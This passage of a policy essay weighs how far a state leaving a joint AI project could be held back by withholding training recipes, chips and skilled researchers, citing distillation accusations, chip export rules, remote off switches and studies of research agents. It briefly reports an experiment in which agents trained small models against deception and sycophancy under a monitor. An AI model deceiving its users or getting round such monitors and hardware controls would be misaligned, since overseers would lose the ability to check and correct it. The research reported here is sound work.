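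DeepSeek's costs give some idea of what a recipe is worth. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, this excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A state that left a joint project with a complete and current recipe could skip much of the excluded work, but it would still have to pay for the final run and enough chips to do it on.

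### Copying the abilities without the method

Distillation lets the developer of a weaker model copy a stronger model's abilities without learning what data, settings or rewards produced them. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest.

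In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from these models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. According to them, the companies hid their requests by routing them through resellers and a grey market of intermediaries, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

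An earlier accusation shows why providers find this hard to detect. In a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might exchange. In Fortune that June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that American export controls did not cover this kind of distillation, so providers had to rely mainly on their terms of use and on closing accounts.

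China's commerce ministry called the advisory's claims groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American firms also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press (2026). DeepSeek had earlier said that V3 learned from data collected on the web, not from synthetic data generated by OpenAI, Claw Times reports.

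The ministry is right that American firms distil too. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, and the American complaint is as much about fake accounts and broken terms of use as about distillation itself.

Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek supposedly took training data for V3 and R1. These came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give for the campaign and at least half a year after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant the updated versions, but most of the American models they list cannot have contributed to the original R1.

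The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Researchers had already objected that evidence for distillation was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days in all, because the American order had suspended it. Moonshot could have collected enough answers in that time for a late stage of post-training, but it could hardly have built the whole model on them.

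Even if the agencies have exaggerated, a joint project should expect that a member with hosted access could distil the project's models. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and to alter their answers slightly when they suspect distillation. Both measures are awkward between allies, because a member government may have good reasons to send millions of questions from its ministries, and would be furious to learn that its partners had altered the answers.

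### How long a lead lasts

The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones roughly indicates how long a leading developer's abilities remain exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that open-weight models achieve. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. This is slightly longer than the lag it found in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

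Other measurements give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking and security skills. A British government institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the real gap in ability better.

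None of these figures directly measures the gap in methods. Buck and Anders point out that open-weight developers have probably used a lot of distillation, which raises a model's scores without giving its developer the methods behind them. The lag in scores therefore understates how far behind they are in methods. If the leading developers shut off access, followers that had depended on distillation would fall further behind. However, open-weight developers also tend to train with less compute and worse data than the leaders, which lowers their scores even where their methods are just as good.

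In a post by Buck and Anders, Buck asks whether a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, would be more useful for making AI go well than a crystal ball that showed what outsiders would know some months from now. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Company employees Buck asked gave similar answers.

This is one well-informed person's guess about information useful for AI safety. Buck also hears a lot of industry gossip, so a typical outsider would presumably gain more from the job than Buck would. Buck considers new algorithms and network designs the least important part of what insiders know, partly because many of them make no difference to safety, but they may matter a lot to a state that wants to build a model. An engineer's knowledge is also incomplete, because companies compartmentalise their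 work and keep secrets from one another. Buck still thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive.

The post is still useful evidence that few large secrets last long. Buck's examples include the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the same discovery, without announcing it, before Google DeepMind published the laws. A joint project that asked a departing state to keep such a method secret would have been protecting something its competitors already had.

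Leads could become longer. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, which shows outsiders what is possible and gives them something to distil. Buck and Anders expect a company that was far ahead, perhaps because its own AI systems were speeding up its research, to face less of this pressure. It could use its best models internally and release only finished products that reveal little about them. Progress would also be faster by then, so a state cut off for two months might miss as much progress as the field now makes in a year. A joint project with no close rival would be in a similar position.

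### What a frozen recipe is worth

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Researchers describe this as growth in effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year (2 to the power of 12/8).

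If a state left a joint project with a complete, up-to-date recipe and never improved it, after one year it would need about three times as much compute as its former partners to train an equally good model, and after two years about nine times as much. At that point, 90,000 chips running the old recipe would achieve about as much as 10,000 running the new one.

Any state with competent engineers would keep updating its recipe by reading papers, studying open-weight models, hiring people and running its own experiments. The table shows how many times as much compute it would need if it learned of every improvement after a fixed delay. Ten months is about how long OpenAI kept o1 secret, and four months is the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models.

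| Time since leaving | Learns nothing new | Learns everything ten months late | Learns everything four months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |

The state's disadvantage stops growing once it begins to learn of each improvement. The remaining members therefore cannot rely only on the state's methods going out of date, and also have to keep their own new methods secret. If the state learned of each improvement after only four months, it could make up for its older methods by using 40 to 50 per cent more compute.

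The threefold figure is only a rough guide because it averages over a period that included the invention of the transformer. A state might lose very little in an ordinary year and a great deal in a year with a major discovery. The period also ended before reasoning models appeared. Ord more recently estimated that the value of a ready-made GPT-4-level model fell fourfold a year. This suggests a similar or slightly faster pace, but the estimate measures a fall in cost, some of which may be due to cheaper chips.

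The same arithmetic helps interpret the open-weight lag. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year. Four months of progress then corresponds to a factor of about 2.5, so a developer with the leaders' methods but only 40 per cent of their compute would be about four months behind. Some open-weight developers probably have less compute than that. They must be making up the difference through distillation or good methods of their own, and nobody can tell from the lag alone how much each contributes.

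An old recipe, like an old model, still works as well as it once did. The state can also update parts of its recipe, for instance by keeping its old way of cleaning data but adopting a newly published way of rewarding good answers. Engineers who understood the old recipe will know which parts are worth replacing and will waste less time on published methods that do not work at scale.

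## Whether chips limit AI as fissile material limits bombs

A state cannot use a training recipe without chips to run it on. Nuclear suppliers could not take back what their partners' engineers had learned, but they could often withhold uranium and plutonium. If a state left a joint AI project, its former partners would hope to withhold chips in the same way. Their success would depend on how far chips share the properties that make fissile material such an effective limit.

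| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | About a dozen states can enrich uranium | One Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company |
| How visible production is | Plants are large, and inspectors can detect traces of uranium and plutonium | The leading factories are few and well known, but finished chips give off nothing distinctive |
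| How long it lasts | Thousands of years or more | Several years of heavy use |
| Whether use consumes it | Yes, in a bomb or a reactor | No, the same chip can do new work every day |
| Threshold amount | A few kilograms | None |
| Effect of better knowledge | Reduces the amount needed somewhat, down to a physical limit | Has reduced the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year |

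Leading AI chips are harder to make than bomb material. Enrichment is the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, because the isotopes (forms of the same element) that engineers have to separate behave almost identically. But Pakistan and North Korea have both enriched uranium for weapons, and neither can make a modern AI chip. A chip supplier therefore starts with more leverage over its partners than a uranium supplier does.

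That hold weakens after delivery because a chip, like a centrifuge, isn't used up when it runs. Cutting off a state's plutonium limits how many bombs it can build, whereas cutting off its chips limits how much computing it can do in a month, and the state can make up part of the difference by waiting.

### A threshold for bombs and none for models

The IAEA publishes a threshold, called a significant quantity, for each kind of nuclear material. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further to use in a weapon, it is the amount containing 75 kilograms.

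A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. It allows for losses during processing and is not the minimum a skilled designer would need. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8.

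Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so these figures help determine how often they come. Moore estimates that lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would require about twice as many inspections, which the IAEA could hardly afford. The exact figure therefore depends partly on budgets and politics, but it also has a physical basis. Too small a lump of plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction, so nobody could build a bomb from 100 grams, however long they worked.

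Running chips for longer can help make up for having fewer of them. If a training run takes 10,000 chips one month, 1,000 of the same chips can do roughly the same work in ten months, provided the model fits in their memory. There is also no single point at which a model begins to count as AI, as Horowitz and Kahn's argument about continuous value implies.

Regulators can still set a numerical threshold, as the US Commerce Department did in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200 fall below 21,000 units each, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), so the threshold equals at least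 570 of them. The H200 itself is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

A threshold like this goes out of date, whereas the IAEA's figures for uranium have been the same since 1980. To keep a state from reaching a fixed ability, in Toner's sense, regulators would have to cut the threshold to about a third each year, and after five years it would be less than half a per cent of its original level. To keep the state away from the frontier, they could let the threshold rise.

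Better knowledge reduces the need for fissile material a little. A good designer can build a bomb with less plutonium than a novice would need, and the gap between the American and IAEA figures suggests that skill might halve the amount. But that is one halving over the whole history of the bomb, while AI developers halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

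### Running a model, testing ideas and training at the frontier

A departing state would want chips to run the model it already had, to test ideas for a better one, and to train that better model. It would need very different numbers of chips for each.

Offering a model to everybody takes far more chips than the few needed to run one copy. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days after releasing it, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The model came close to the leading American systems, according to Yu (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. Moonshot had enough chips to develop a strong model but too few to supply everyone who wanted it, as Heim's argument would predict.

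Testing new ideas has taken surprisingly little computing power. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. It uses the original papers to estimate how many calculations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half needed less capacity than eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. The inventors of the transformer used single machines with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

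Eight H100s are about 1 per cent of the threshold in the November rule. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival states, which already have enough chips for that work. A departing state with a modest university cluster would also have enough.

Barnett acknowledges that the count leaves out a lot. Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked, so the count omits the computing used in failed ones. It also omits closed developers' work and everything in post-training. And the hardware behind new innovations has roughly doubled in speed every year. If that trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s, more than the rule's threshold.

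Barnett also counts each innovation once, whether it made training slightly more efficient or changed the whole field. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute the innovations saved and found that the most valuable ones save more at larger scales. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the kind of network that developers used for language before the transformer. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early transformer had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

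The other large gain came from dividing compute between model size and training data according to the Chinchilla scaling laws. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, counting every doubling equally. On small training runs, all the innovations combined cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 for large runs. Someone with few chips therefore gains much less from modern methods than someone with many.

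The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Kimi K2 has tens of thousands of times as many. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the exact multipliers are sensitive to small errors in the trend, and they did not test data selection, reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Their finding that the advantage grows with scale is more reliable than any individual number.

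*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the disagreement as a choice of formula. The conventional one is

capability = quality of methods × training compute

Under this formula, a state with a tenth of the compute can keep up by finding methods ten times as good. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which a state that lacks the compute to exploit better methods gains nothing from them until it gets more chips. Chips would then limit AI much as plutonium limits bombs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the truth lies between the two, since better methods helped at small scale, but less than at large scale.

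Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are compatible, because a researcher can discover a method on a small cluster and still need a large one to benefit from it fully. Aaron Scher combines them in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper on how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

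The two big gains in Gundlach's reconstruction differ in how much computing it took to recognise them. The transformer's advantage was already visible on one machine, but recognising the better way of dividing compute took larger experiments. An earlier set of scaling laws had got it wrong, partly because they were based on models that were too small. A state with few chips could find an advance like the transformer but might repeat the mistake in the earlier scaling laws. Such a state would be in a better position if it had just left a joint project, because its engineers would already know which methods had worked at full scale and would need large experiments only for later ones. Scher notes that it is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing slows frontier research as a whole.

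### The rising cost of the frontier

Estimates of the growth in frontier training compute vary with the models that researchers count. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it at about fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold growth for notable models in general, and mention that the trend is steeper for the top model at each date. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports a doubling every six months over 15 years, or fourfold a year.

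The same paper states that companies' investment in compute tripled each year. The remaining growth, a factor of about 1.3, matches Barnett's figure for the yearly improvement in computing per dollar. So the growth has come mostly from developers spending more, and much less from better chips. A state that left with a fixed number of chips would fall behind mainly because its former partners kept buying more.

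If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a cluster just large enough for a frontier training run when the state left would have a fifth of the compute needed a year later and a twenty-fifth after two years. Chips therefore limit access to the frontier more severely each year, whereas a state needs no more plutonium for a first bomb today than the United States did in 1945. If companies stopped multiplying their spending, the state's old chips would lose their relative value much more slowly.

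### China under American chip controls

China is the best available example of a country with skilled engineers, good methods and restricted access to chips, although it has never been a partner in the kind of project this comparison is about. The United States has limited China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022.

For years Chinese companies could avoid some of these limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A November 2026 rule is meant to stop this, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. The rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large contract between several buildings. It also extends licensing to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days,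 until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If the forecast is right, losing rented chips would seriously delay a strong developer. The extra six months would be longer than the average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026.

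It is only a forecast, and it assumes a complete cutoff, whereas the rule allows licences and does not cover small amounts of computing. The evidence from Moonshot's rival Z.AI is harder to interpret. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but the model was already late for other reasons.

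Distillation can partly substitute for chips, because a developer that can copy another model's abilities needs less computing power to develop its own. Reuters warns in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. American companies and their government restricted both at once in 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell which restriction caused any delay. Z.AI found another partial substitute for chips in a new model design. The company says this design lets GLM-5.4, the 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, match models three or four times its size.

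Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Even if Kratsios is right about the facts, the Thai arrangement may have been legal at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about earlier deals of this kind contestable.

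American prosecutors have also brought cases over alleged schemes to move at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100s and H200s into restricted markets, according to TechInformed. That much money buys perhaps a thousand chips, which would be plenty for the small experiments in Barnett's study but would hardly matter in a frontier training run. Smugglers can therefore supply a research programme much more easily than they can supply a frontier developer.

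The controls have also changed with American politics. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. Ten months later the government tightened the rules on renting. In early December Congress was considering further limits for the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A group of allies would have to maintain a common policy through changes of government in several countries.

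China's own chips do not yet make up for those it loses to American restrictions. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists immature Chinese chip technology among the reasons the country's models may fall as much as nine months behind. Moonshot's forecast also suggests a shortage, since a company that could get enough good Chinese chips would have little to fear from losing Nvidia's. But experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (AFP, Deccan Chronicle, 2026) say that although the restrictions reduce access in the short term, they give Beijing another reason to speed up domestic production. How quickly that production grows accounts for most of the difference between Rhodium Group's high and low forecasts of America's advantage in 2030.

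Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of chip controls. But the controls were never complete, so this record can't be used to predict what a complete cutoff would do. It is also impossible to observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. The experience is reasonable evidence that denying chips causes delays of months, but weak evidence about longer delays. A smaller country that left a joint project would be easier to hold back than China in one respect, because it could not expect to build its own chip industry.

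### Chips on a former member's soil

When a member leaves, the chips it has installed at home stay there. Its former partners might have a legal claim on how it uses them. The November rule, for example, applies when a chip's use later changes, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. But as with American claims on nuclear equipment, someone would have to enforce the claim inside a country that had just broken with its allies.

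The chips would be useful for years. Cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and chips can last longer. By Barnett's figure, a dollar spent on a new chip buys about 3.7 times as much computing after five years. A company would then have good commercial reasons to replace its old chips, but a government that couldn't buy new ones would keep paying for electricity to run the old ones.

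Breakdowns would reduce the number of working chips only gradually. In a 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and their memory caused 220 of them. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault in a year, though a restart clears some faults and the rest may be repairable. Failures disrupt large training runs most, because one failed chip can stop all the others until the system restarts. In everyday use, operators can send the work to another machine.

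A cut-off state could not order replacement chips, cables or cooling equipment from its old suppliers. It would also lose software updates and support from the manufacturer's engineers, though software it had already installed would generally keep working. It could stock up on spare parts before leaving, or take parts from some servers to repair others. Iran used methods like these, along with smuggled parts, to keep some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the 1979 revolution.

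The former partners could do more if they could turn the chips off remotely, but as of late 2026 they can't do this with standard Nvidia chips. Wccftech reports that, according to Nvidia, no one, including Nvidia itself, can remotely disable its processors. Nvidia has also argued against adding a kill switch because attackers could exploit it. The off switches that Forethought proposes for a joint project would therefore need to be custom-built or act on something else in the data centre, such as the power supply.

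Technology for checking a chip's location has come closer to practical use. Nvidia has built software for this and demonstrated it privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The chip exchanges messages with a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 150 kilometres away. The location feature was to be optional, and Nvidia says customers choose whether to install its wider monitoring service. A state in dispute with its suppliers would presumably not opt in.

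American legislators want to make such checks compulsory. Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a security mechanism, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department could choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

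Location checks would do little to recall chips from a former partner. They help against smugglers, who hide where a chip has gone, but the members of a joint project would already know where its data centres were. The checks could reveal that the former partner had moved or sold its chips, but they could not stop it from using them. To do that, the members would have to agree, before installing the chips, on a way to disable them, and any government that paid for a data centre on its own territory would have good reason to object.

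## Whether an AI model can replace the skilled people

A departing state can do little with the chips it keeps unless it has people who know what to run on them. Nuclear suppliers could rely to some extent on a similar need for skilled people, because owning a warhead does not teach a state how to machine plutonium. But a model that can do AI research can write training code, propose experiments and interpret results, so anyone who copies its weights also gets some of the skill needed to build such a model.

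A model's weights do not normally contain the recipe used to train it. Unless its developers trained it on their internal code and documents, a model has learned about AI research mainly from public papers and programs and from practice on similar tasks, not from work on the project that built it. Its value to a departing state depends on how much of frontier development people can't learn by reading, and on whether models have learned that part.

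### The tacit layer in AI development

Some of the know-how in AI development is tacit. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the engineers who had trained OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Over about two months on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the training error suddenly shot up, the engineers would go back to a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and try again. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had been public for two years, but it did not explain how to make these decisions.

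Training a model seems to depend less on this kind of skill than it once did. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model while training V3 in 2024. By then, published settings and better software probably incorporated some of the judgement recorded in Meta's logbook, much as a machine came to automate laboratory skill in PCR. DeepSeek had started only in 2023, although its parent company already had AI staff and thousands of chips.

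Edward Raff's 2019 study of replication also suggests that papers leave things out. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162. When Raff asked authors for help, the attempt usually succeeded if they replied and almost always failed if they didn't. Physicists similarly needed one of Lawrence's students to build a cyclotron. But authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, which could explain some of the difference. Most of the papers described experiments far smaller than a frontier training run.

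People with this skill are rare, but much less rare than bomb designers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development. The United States had about fifty to seventy good weapons designers in the late 1980s. The comparison is crude because a bomb programme also needs many non-designers, but it suggests that a departing state would find more people to hire and that the skill is unlikely to die out.

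### Agents that beat researchers' ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did research with little human help. The agents worked on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

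Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could not have the small model imitate Claude, because a monitor rejected any method that relied on a stronger model's outputs.

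Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result on a test from 40 to 70 per cent would score 50 per cent. The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

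For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20 per cent.

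The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. Their check for side effects was also lenient. The small models passed it even though they became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them.

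Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, so on these tasks a state that had the agents but no experienced researchers to guide them would have lost little. It would also have needed little contact with the outside world. Cutting off the agents' internet access made no detectable difference. Removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29 to 21 per cent, but a departing state could keep a survey on a disk. The internet and survey tests were each a single run, so they are only suggestive.

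Chen and colleagues also tried using a model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which raised that version's score on a behavioural test to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. A departing state would want this kind of help with a successor to its old model. But Anthropic had already done the pre-training, which takes far more chips, and people had decided what the test should measure.

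### Judgement with and without a score

Every task in the August study came with a score, so the agents could find out within an hour whether an idea had worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also scored its tasks but tried to separate judgement from programming. The model being tested only described experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks, such as selecting pre-training data, could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

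Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed

A model that takes 20 hours to match what an expert did in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Choosing the next experiment is a large part of what people mean by research judgement, and on small tasks with a clear score, a copy of the weights now includes that skill.

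The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. But an expert can explain the habit of repeating experiments in a sentence, just as one can explain wearing gloves to assemble a centrifuge, so humans may not keep this advantage for long.

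Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' submissions by how much they departed from published work. It found no wholly new component in any of them or in the experts' submissions, so the test provides little evidence about whether models or experts are better at coming up with new ideas. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that could be chance, but one would expect a drop if models depend on quick feedback.

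TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this. It compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

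With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance. The human standard is also unreliable. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 77 per cent after the researchers had discussed them and Baig and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. If experts agree this little, a state that lost access to them might lose less than it feared.

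Models did much better on TasteVal, which measures results, than on TASTE, which measures agreement with experts. This may be partly because experts' preferences are a poor guide to which research succeeds. But TASTE also required models to decide without any feedback, and a frontier training run is closer to that than to a 40-hour experiment, because it takes months and a state with few chips may be able to attempt it only once. Almost all the evidence that models have good judgement comes from tasks where mistakes have minor consequences.

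### How laboratories use their own models

Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents are already automating a large amount of AI research and development at leading developers. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still described humans as important in the process.

According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that threshold as help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant carries out research that someone else has chosen.

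A later review by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, fits this description. Astra solves very hard problems but often struggles to work out what its user wanted, and it is most useful when somebody has set up the work to require little wisdom. This is only one reviewer's impression of one model.

The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes would be a poor measure of how well the laboratory could manage without its skilled staff. Even if AI wrote all the code, the laboratory could still depend on a few dozen researchers to decide what the code should test and when to abandon a training run.

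### What this means for recall

If models can carry out research but not direct it, a departing state with the weights still needs experienced people, though far fewer than before. The Soviet bomb designers needed a large staff to repeat calculations and tests. Agents could do most of the equivalent work in AI, and they are cheap. Anthropic said that an earlier project, in which nine agents did a total of 800 hours of research, cost about $18,000. Former partners could still gain something by keeping their best researchers from moving to the departing state, but it might need only a handful of them.

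If models can also direct research, a state's access to research skill depends almost entirely on who holds the weights. Limits on hiring and travel would do little to hold back a state that had a copy. Keeping the weights on the project's own machines would be much more effective, because a state that lost its hosted access would also lose the research skill the model supplied.

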